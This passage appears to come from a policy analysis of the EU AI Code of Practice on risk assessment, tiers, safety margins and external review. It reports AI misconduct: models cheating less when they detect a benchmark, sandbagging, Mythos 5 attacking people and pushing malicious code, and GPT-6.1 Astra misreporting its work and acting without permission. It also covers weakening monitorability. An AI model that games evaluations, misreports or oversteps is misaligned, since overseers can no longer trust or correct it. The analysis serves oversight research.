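*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the scores that providers often publish on well-known benchmarks can also serve as evidence about systemic risk. The study used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of them in common use at large AI companies and one a newer exam written by experts. A language model labelled each question according to which of the Code's capabilities and propensities it tests. To check the labels, human experts classified 597 of the questions. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

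More than half of the questions tested models' tendency to make things up. Only 31 tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested the ability to act autonomously. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, all of which matter for loss of control.

The researchers also grouped the questions under the Code's four specified risks:

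| Specified risk | Share of questions relevant to it |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation is far too high. Almost all the questions it counts are about false statements and bias, and many of those are ordinary exam questions on which a wrong answer counts as a made-up fact. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

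The study shows that scores on these six benchmarks are not enough for a risk assessment under the Code. It excluded coding benchmarks and the specialised tests that companies and outside evaluators often keep confidential, so it doesn't show that companies leave the other risks untested. The list of risk sources has also grown, from the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that Prandi and colleagues used to 14 and ten in the final Code. The added capability is causing persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

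Benchmarks designed for safety come closer to what the Code needs. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, reviewed them for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The report gives the author's opinion rather than the Commission's and draws on the third draft of the Code. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. One manipulation test measures whether an AI can persuade another AI to transfer money, which is weak evidence about how people would react. For loss of control, Vanschoren points to METR's measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. This indicates how much a model can do on its own, but not whether it would resist being shut down.

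Vanschoren's main proposal is that a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high general capabilities or if safety benchmarks reveal harmful tendencies. The second criterion could catch a model that is mediocre overall but unusually willing or able to help with an attack. To limit the burden of testing, all general-purpose models would first take a basic capability screen with some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only those that exceeded a set threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for sensitive uses would go on to more demanding tests.

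The proposal would close a gap, since a general capability score can miss a specific danger. But it fits poorly with the Act's focus on the most advanced models. The Commission would also have to rely on benchmarks to designate weaker models, and Vanschoren describes these benchmarks as immature and limited in coverage. There is a stronger case for using them within a risk assessment, where a signatory can combine them with other evidence.

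### Measuring manipulation: the persuasion experiments

Manipulation is difficult to test with questions and answers because what matters is the effect on people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured that effect directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, or to a neutral control chat, and asked them to rate the position again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the AI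 shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

A second experiment helps explain the advantage. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under this restriction and about 37 without it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A provider that elicited only short, slow replies when testing its model would therefore have missed most of its advantage.

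The effect extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, conversations with professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and conversations with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

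For a risk assessment, this study is much better evidence than a benchmark score because it has a control group, a demanding human comparison and a measure of how long the effect lasts. But it doesn't estimate systemic risk. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and a real campaign would struggle to get that much attention. A provider would also need to estimate how many people a manipulator could reach, and to compare the model with less advanced models as well as with people.

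### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The Code lists this ability as a possible source of systemic risk. It also requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

Recent findings suggest that evaluating models is becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. Monitoring usually means having another AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning,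 and evaluators depend on the same material. The Code suggests using reasoning traces to support internal validity, provided that they are legible and represent what happens inside the model. If they don't, evaluators will find it harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it detected the test.

Developers have begun to measure how often models treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026), cites the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

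*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), describes a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told that a task is part of a benchmark. The task was one that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the original instructions, but in 7% when a line at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it tentative. But an evaluator who had run only the version with the extra line would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without it.

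The same uncertainty affects larger evaluations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after the AISI cyber incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. Either could produce the same good result, so the result can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

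An invented calculation shows how much confidence is at stake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A test would reveal the tendency 90% of the time, and a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well in 80% of cases. The test would then reveal the tendency only 18% of the time, and the chance of danger after a pass would still be about 17%, so the evaluators would have learned almost nothing. More runs won't help if the model recognises every one of them. Evaluators need tests that are harder to distinguish from real use, or comparisons like peralice's that measure how much the model's behaviour depends on the cues.

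When a model may suspect that it is being tested, bad results are more informative than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

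### Modelling the path to harm

Risk modelling sets out the steps by which a model's behaviour in tests could lead to harm in the world. The Code requires signatories to build this modelling on their risk scenarios and to use the information and test results they have gathered.

For the hospital scenario, a simple model has three steps. The percentages are invented, and each assumes that the previous step has succeeded.

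| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| The group finds an unknown flaw in the maintenance program | 20% | 30% |
| It turns the flaw into a working attack | 25% | 50% |
| It reaches many hospitals before anyone stops it | 40% | 40% |
| All three steps succeed | 2% | 6% |

No single step becomes more than twice as likely, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds triples. A provider that tested only the first step would find it 50% more likely to succeed and miss most of the increase in risk. Agent tasks and uplift studies can inform the first two rows of the table, but the third depends on the hospitals' defences and needs information from outside the model.

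The 6% in this table is the chance that a real attack succeeds from beginning to end, whereas the 6% from the 50 failed runs was a limit on how often a model completes one test task. A provider that uses a test score in a risk estimate needs to explain how the two relate.

### Estimating probability and severity

The last step is to combine the probability of harm with its severity. In the simplest case, expected yearly harm is the number of serious attempts per year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage if it does. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year and a successful attack causes €5 billion of damage (again, both figures are invented):

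- Without the model: 1 × 0.02 × €5 billion = €100 million a year
- With the model: 1 × 0.06 × €5 billion = €300 million a year

The model adds €200 million a year to the expected harm. This is an average, and in most years there would be no damage. Over ten years, the chance of at least one successful attack rises from 18% to 46%.

The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. The table shows how it varies when one assumption changes at a time, with amounts in millions of euros a year.

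| Changed assumption | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Success with the model is 3%, not 6% | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Success with the model is 12%, not 6% | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| Success without the model is 4%, not 2% | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| There are five attempts a year, not one | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Damage is €1 billion, not €5 billion | 20 | 60 | 40 |
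| Damage is €50 billion, not €5 billion | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| The model attracts two additional attempts a year | 100 | 900 | 800 |

The largest changes come from the damage and the number of attempts, which no test of the model can measure. If a model makes attacks easier, more groups may try, as in the last row, and an estimate based only on the success rate would leave out these extra attempts.

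The estimate also depends on the provider's safeguards. Suppose the 6% applies to a model with no working safeguards, and any group blocked by safeguards falls back on its old methods, with a 2% chance of success. If the safeguards stop nine groups out of ten, the average chance of success is 2.4% and the model adds €20 million a year. If they stop only half, it adds €100 million. Appendix 3.3 therefore requires providers to test safeguards more thoroughly the more they rely on them to call the risk acceptable. The tests must include deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards and must assess whether the safeguards will become less effective over time.

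If a filter blocks 99% of individual attempts, a group that makes 200 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The relevant figure is therefore how many determined groups the safeguards stop, which is harder to measure than how many single requests they block.

Under the Code, a signatory may express risk as a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines verbal ratings of probability and impact, or numerical ranges. Estimates in euros aren't required. Verbal ratings are sometimes more honest, because money is a poor measure of damage to democracy or fundamental rights, and invented precision can mislead. But they hide the assumptions behind them. For example, if there is one attempt a year, with a 3% to 12% chance of success and damage of €1 billion to €50 billion, expected yearly harm with the model could be anywhere from €30 million to €6 billion.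 Two analysts could accept that range and still disagree about whether it is "moderate". A signatory that uses a verbal score can avoid this problem by stating the range and the assumptions that affect it most.

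## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reporting it

After a signatory has estimated a model's risks, Commitment 4 of the Code allows it to develop the model further, place it on the market or use it only if it judges each systemic risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. The signatory sets its own criteria in its Framework, the standing document on how it handles systemic risks. It then applies them to each model and explains the result to the AI Office in a Model Report.

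### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a measurable level of capability or risk at which a model needs stated safeguards. Signatories must define tiers for each of the four specified risks. For a risk they identified themselves, such as discrimination, they can use other criteria if tiers don't suit it. Tiers must refer to what the model can do and may also refer to what it tends to do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the provider chooses safeguards before a model needs them.

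In METR's sample Framework of August 2025, the tier for cyber offence starts when a model can succeed half the time at attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to protect the model's parameters from theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber functions, watch for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough. It also leaves the developer to define the tier for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires a measurable one. A provider could set that tier at a stated advantage over skilled human persuaders, measured in an experiment like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues.

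A model can reach a tier and still be released. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety policy. A model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company released it with stronger safeguards. If a model reaches the highest tier in its provider's Framework, the provider must add a higher one.

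The safeguards have to be as specific as the tier. If a provider's Framework commits it only to "enhanced protection" when a model scores 60% on a test, an outsider cannot check whether the provider has complied. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by experts convened by GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, therefore recommends tying each capability threshold to named responses.

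### The safety margin

A test score is an uncertain guide to what a model can do, so the signatory must add a safety margin before comparing the score with the tier. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have missed part of its ability, and that people may find ways around the safeguards.

In a hypothetical example, a tier for cyber offence begins at 60% success on a set of 100 attack tasks, and a model scores 48%. The provider's records show that better elicitation later raised the scores of similar models by 10 to 15 percentage points.

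| Safety margin | Score plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 58% | Below the tier |
| 12 points | 60% | In the tier |
| 15 points | 63% | In the tier |

With the same test result, the provider can release the model with its existing safeguards if the margin is 10, but has to treat the model as if it had reached the tier if the margin is 15.

A margin of 15 covers every case in the provider's records. A margin of 10 is enough only if this model improves no more than the least improved of the earlier ones. The Code requires a margin to take into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a provider with these records would struggle to justify 10.

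Even a 15-point margin may be too small, because elicitation is only one source of error. If evaluators ran each of the 100 tasks once, the 95% confidence interval around 48% runs from about 38% to 58%. Sampling error alone could therefore take up all of a 10-point margin and leave only about five points of a 15-point margin for weak elicitation and other errors.

The rule for scoring refusals can matter as much as the margin. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. If six of the failures in the invented test were refusals, this rule would raise the score from 48% to 54%, and the model would reach the tier even with a margin of 10. The rule is cautious, since someone who removed the model's safeguards would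 also remove its refusals. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an identical model.

If a model doesn't pass, the signatory can add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or keep it off the market, and it must then repeat the assessment before it proceeds. The same applies if the signatory can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. In the example, a provider that expects better attack tools within weeks shouldn't rely on today's 48%.

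### The overall risk

A model can pass on every separate risk and still be too dangerous as a whole. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider accepts up to a 3% yearly chance of serious harm from any one risk and up to 5% from all of them together. It estimates 2% for each of the four specified risks. If they are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year is:

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

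The model passes four times but fails overall. In practice, adding the risks is harder, because most tiers measure capabilities, and nobody can add a score on attack tasks to an effect on people's opinions. The risks can also reinforce each other. For example, a model that escapes human control is more dangerous if it is also good at breaking into computers. The Code requires signatories to describe and justify how they judge the overall risk, but doesn't suggest a method.

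### A release that OpenAI abandoned

In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

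The case shows why tiers based only on capability are too narrow. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, and a provider whose Framework measured only what models can do might have treated it as a slightly stronger version of a model already on sale. The Code lets signatories include behavioural tendencies in their tiers but doesn't require them to. A careful provider would also set a limit on behaviour, such as a maximum rate at which a model may exceed its instructions.

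Commitment 4 also covers the provider's own use of a model, so it can still apply after a release is cancelled. If staff kept using the shelved model to write software, the company would still have to determine that the risk of that use was acceptable. The AI Office might never see the assessment, because a provider must submit a Model Report only when it places a model on the market.

### How quickly an assessment ages

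AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the institute's small, weakly defended range. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had compromised its hardest range, a well-protected company network, without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

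The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The results therefore don't show that either model could break into a real company that was watching for intruders. They also concern different models, so they don't show that any model on sale in April had become more dangerous by December.

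These results do show how quickly a provider's plans can become outdated. If a Framework from April 2026 had defined its next cyber tier as breaking into a hardened company network and predicted that a model would reach it in 2028, the prediction would have been wrong within eight months, and the provider might not have had the safeguards ready. The Code requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must state their assumptions. Given these results, a provider would need a very good explanation for forecasting a single date several years away.

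### Who decides and who checks

Commitment 8 requires a signatory to establish who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that is presumed sufficient if it suits the risks of the signatory's models.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council or board |
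| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help with the risk work and check it | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the supervisory board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit or a similar person, with outside auditors where appropriate |

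Under this arrangement, the executives who want to release a model also manage its risks, and a colleague who isn't responsible for the product checks their work. This makes sense because the head of research, unlike an auditor, can change a training run. But it works only if the checker has some power, and the Code doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto or specify who makes the final decision. In the invented example, the head of product might want a margin of 10 and the risk officer a margin of 15. A good Framework would specify who settles the disagreement and when it goes to the board.

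Under the Code, the company's management must also make sure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and pay and promotion rules that don't reward excessive risk-taking. The company should not retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

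In October 2026, almost three months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission published a study of these duties, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study identifies the division of responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a detailed checklist. Companies can compare their own arrangements with the checklist, but it can't show whether a risk officer would prevail in a disagreement with the head of product.

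### The Framework

The Framework describes how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. It contains the tiers and other criteria, the reasons for them, the safeguards required at each tier, and forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers. It also sets when during development the provider runs quick tests, and allocates the four responsibilities. The provider must state whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, and if so, through what process.

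A signatory must review its Framework at least every 12 months after it places a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to believe that it isn't following the Framework or that the Framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident with a similar model could be such a reason. In the review, the signatory assesses whether the Framework suits the models it expects to have over the next year, and records every time it departed from its own rules and why.

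Nothing in the Code expressly forbids a signatory to change its tiers, even to move the start of a tier from 60% to 70% when a model is about to reach 60%. But the signatory has to record how and why it changed the Framework, and the AI Office receives the new version within five business days of its approval. The timing of a change can also suggest why it was made. A provider can defend raising a tier if new research shows that the old one was too strict, but not if the only new fact is that its next model would have crossed the line.

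### The Model Report

The Framework sets out general rules, and the Model Report applies them to one model. The most important part of the report is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the invented example, the provider might write that its justification fails if anyone gets the model to score above 55% on the attack tasks. This makes the report more useful because the provider commits in advance to what result would change its conclusion.

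The rest of the report contains the evidence and background for that judgment:

- a description of the model, how the provider intends it to behave, and how people are likely to use it;
- the risks the provider identified, its estimates, and the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
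- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons why there were none;
- how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, and any advance that changes the risks more widely, such as a much cheaper training method.

The random samples make it harder for a provider to show only its best results. Five samples are too few to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but the AI Office can ask for more.

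The deadlines for the two documents are as follows.

| Document or step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approval of the Framework inside the company | Four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Framework to the AI Office | Five business days after approval |
| Model Report to the AI Office | By the time of release |
| Full Model Report, if the provider uses the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later |
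| Updated Model Report to the AI Office | Five business days after approval |
| Regular update for a provider's most capable models | At least every six months |

The AI Office doesn't have to approve either document before release. It may receive the Model Report on the day the model goes on sale, so its review will often begin after the public has started using the model. Providers must send the Office both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions to a Model Report.

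The delay of 15 business days weakens the review further. A provider may use it only if the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, and the provider must immediately supply an interim report. That report contains the justification and any wider changes to the risks, but doesn't have to include the full test results. For three weeks, the Office may therefore know why a company considers its model safe without having the evidence to check. It can prevent this by refusing to treat the delay as routine.

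A signatory must update the report earlier if something seriously undermines its justification. This might be a serious incident or near miss, a change in how people use the model, or a better test method that shows the original assessment was inaccurate. Research like AISI's cyber range results could require an update if it showed that attackers can get much more out of an older model than its provider assumed. The Code requires only that the signatory finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". But if the provider itself makes the update necessary by changing the model, for example by giving it new tools, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

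A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and surroundings haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The first exception is reasonable for the model itself, but attackers and their tools may have changed since the last update. The provider must still update if such changes weaken the justification, though this depends on the provider noticing them.

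The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would help someone defeat the safeguards. The summaries must describe the results and the safeguards, but only at a high level. A reader may therefore learn that a model is "below the cyber tier" without learning whether the margin was 10 points or 15.

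### Similarly safe or safer models

Companies release many variants of their models, and a full assessment of each would often repeat earlier work. The Code therefore relaxes some duties for a model that is no riskier than an already assessed "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a small coding model might be as safe as the reference model for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

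Three conditions apply. The provider must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. The model must score no higher than the reference model on state-of-the-art light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference, for example in safeguards or behaviour, that could materially increase the risk. The provider must justify all this in the Model Report.

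If the model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to use independent external evaluators for that risk before release or give outsiders access to study the model afterwards. The provider may also be exempt from the six-monthly updates and the duty to publish a summary. It still has to identify the risks and send the AI Office a Model Report.

The exemption saves effort when little can go wrong, such as when a provider releases a smaller, weaker version of a model it has tested thoroughly. It becomes dangerous when a provider uses it repeatedly. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 48% on the invented attack tasks, and each successor scores two points more than the one before. Each gain looks minor, but the sixth successor scores 60% and reaches the tier. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, which should prevent such a chain. However, the Code is unclear on whether an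 assessment shortened by an earlier exemption counts as full. The safest practice is to compare every new model with the last one that went through all the steps.

Benchmarks can also be too easy. If the old and new models both score 98%, the test can't show that one is far more capable. The third condition refers to known differences, so a provider that looks less carefully for differences is more likely to qualify. A small model might behave as badly as GPT-6.1 Astra did while scoring lower on every capability benchmark, and its maker would discover this only by testing its behaviour.

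Some reference models have never been assessed under the Code. Samwald and colleagues allow any model to serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters mainly for smaller models, since a new flagship would normally outperform anything from that time. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps after an incident, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped. The model that relied on it can stay on the market during that time unless another rule requires the provider to act.

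### Companies as judges of their own limits

The main objection to Commitment 4 is that a company sets its own limits and then decides whether it has stayed within them, with a financial interest in both decisions. Martino Lena adds that many of these choices look technical but are value judgments. One example is OpenAI's treatment of refusals, which reflects a preference for overestimating a model's ability rather than missing it. Another is its decision to release GPT-6 Astra after finding that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's alignment and committed to accepting no further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning. Even with better measurements of how much harder monitoring has become, deciding how much loss is acceptable would still be a value judgment.

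Defenders of the Code can reply that a provider must justify its tiers and margins to the AI Office, which receives the full documents and can reject the reasoning. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so a provider can't settle the question by citing its own Framework. The Code also requires measurable tiers, a margin that reflects past errors, and methods that are at least state-of-the-art. A provider that chose a margin of 10 despite the record of 10 to 15 would have to defend that choice in writing.

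This reply is convincing for a choice as plainly weak as that one, but less convincing when the evidence supports several defensible answers, because the Office has no common limit to apply. Two companies with identical models could set the tier at 50% and 70%, each with good reasons. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations are already hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Office also reviews most of this material after the release decision, when a rejection means restricting or withdrawing a product that customers use. The Office's ability to test a report's claims is therefore as important as its right to receive the report.

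OpenAI applied its own standard and cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that self-imposed limits can constrain a company. But the cancellation doesn't show how OpenAI treats models that narrowly meet the standard, and OpenAI also set the standard itself.

As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make value judgments. Providers would have to place their decisions on this list and state the principles behind them. The Office could then see, for instance, which companies count refusals as successes. Providers could still decide as they wished, so this would reveal an unusually lenient company but not stop it.

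Common limits would go further, and the idea has some support in the industry. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Martino Lena thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to fix safety standards while the technology changes so fast, and AISI's results support that view for fixed scores. A common method would go out of date more slowly. For example, the AI Office could expect every signatory to add at least the largest elicitation gain on record for similar models. That rule would put the invented model in the tier whichever company built it, and the margin would change as new results came in.

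## Should independent review be compulsory?

The AI Office often receives a provider's evidence only when the model goes on sale, so an outside test may be the only time anyone without a stake in the model checks it before release. The AI Act does not clearly require such a test, and the Code requires one only from companies that sign it.

### How far it is compulsory now

Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. The Act comes closest to requiring them in Recital 114, under which testing takes place "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help to interpret a law but create no duties of their own. A provider that tests only in-house can rely on the word "or", though critics can argue that in-house testing is not "appropriate" for a model that could help criminals attack hospitals.

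Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, describes external evaluation as mandatory "in most circumstances". However, the appendix covers only model evaluations, so no outsider has to review the company's risk estimate, its safety margin or its decision to release.

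Providers that do not adhere to the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Such a provider could argue that its own testing is good enough, but the AI Office made that argument harder in October 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which presents a workshop report, describes the involvement of external evaluators as "a key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, citing Article 55(1)(b). The Office is therefore interpreting a general duty to include outside testing, though the Court of Justice could disagree.

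The Commission's position on the Code raises some doubt about this reading. The Commission maintains that the Code cannot extend the obligations in the Act. If so, either the Act already requires outside testing of some models, or Appendix 3.5 describes one of several good ways to comply. The best textual support for the first view is Article 55(1)(a), which requires evaluation protocols that reflect the state of the art. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that leading companies increasingly rely on external evaluations before release. As this becomes more common, it gets harder for a company to present purely internal testing as the state of the art. The company could still reply that Article 55(1)(a) concerns how a test works, not who runs it.

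The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's requirement with the practice of eight developers, including some that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### How the requirement took shape

| Date | Text | Position on outside review |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Parliament's version of the Act | Mentions independent experts; readers disagreed on whether it required them |
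| 2024 | The AI Act | Nothing in Article 55; a recital mentions internal or external testing |
| November 2024 | First draft of the Code | "Sufficient" independent expert testing before release |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the Code | Outside assessment of systemic risk before release, unless the model is sufficiently safe |
| July 2025 | Final Code | Outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions |

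The European Parliament's version contained an article on "foundation models", an earlier term for much the same technology. The law firm Sidley, in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), read the article as allowing providers to rely on independent experts. Microsoft read it as an obligation and asked the negotiators to delete the references to them. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the company said it had already committed to arranging independent audits of its own new and highly capable models, but it called "a strict and blanket requirement" for every foundation model disproportionate. It also considered the requirement unworkable because the audit market was new and short of expertise, and it was unclear who would count as an independent expert.

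The final Act left independent experts out of Article 55, as Microsoft had asked, although its paper cannot show how much influence the company had.

The independent experts who drafted the Code then restored the idea. Their November 2024 draft, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, suggested the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as testers. The article points out that this went beyond the Act, asks whether the AI Office had the expertise, and notes that the testers would learn a great deal about the technology they examined.

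By March 2025, outside review was a separate commitment in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories would obtain independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release and help outsiders explore the model afterwards. Technology's Legal Edge mentions "earlier discussions about removing" the requirement, but not who wanted this or when. Gil Gasiola still called the duty controversial in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a few days after the final text appeared.

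The final text kept the requirement but narrowed it. The third draft required outsiders to assess the risk, partly by testing the model, but under the final version they only have to test it. An evaluator who finds that a model succeeds at 48% of attack tasks has done what Appendix 3.5 requires, even if the provider then adds an indefensibly small margin.

### What the companies accept

The leading developers do not reject outside review. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the uses of such review at length in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published less than a month after the Code. Outsiders can confirm a company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods to see whether a safety conclusion holds up. They can also supply knowledge the company lacks, for example about biological weapons.

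The Forum and the Code differ on who decides when outside assessment is needed. According to the Forum, outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal processes, and developers choose the timing and depth most likely to produce useful results. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a targeted check of the company's own work may be enough. The Forum also suggests that employees sufficiently independent of the testing team could carry out open-ended assessments. Under the Code, outside evaluation is the default, and employees cannot substitute for outside evaluators even if they are independent of the testing team.

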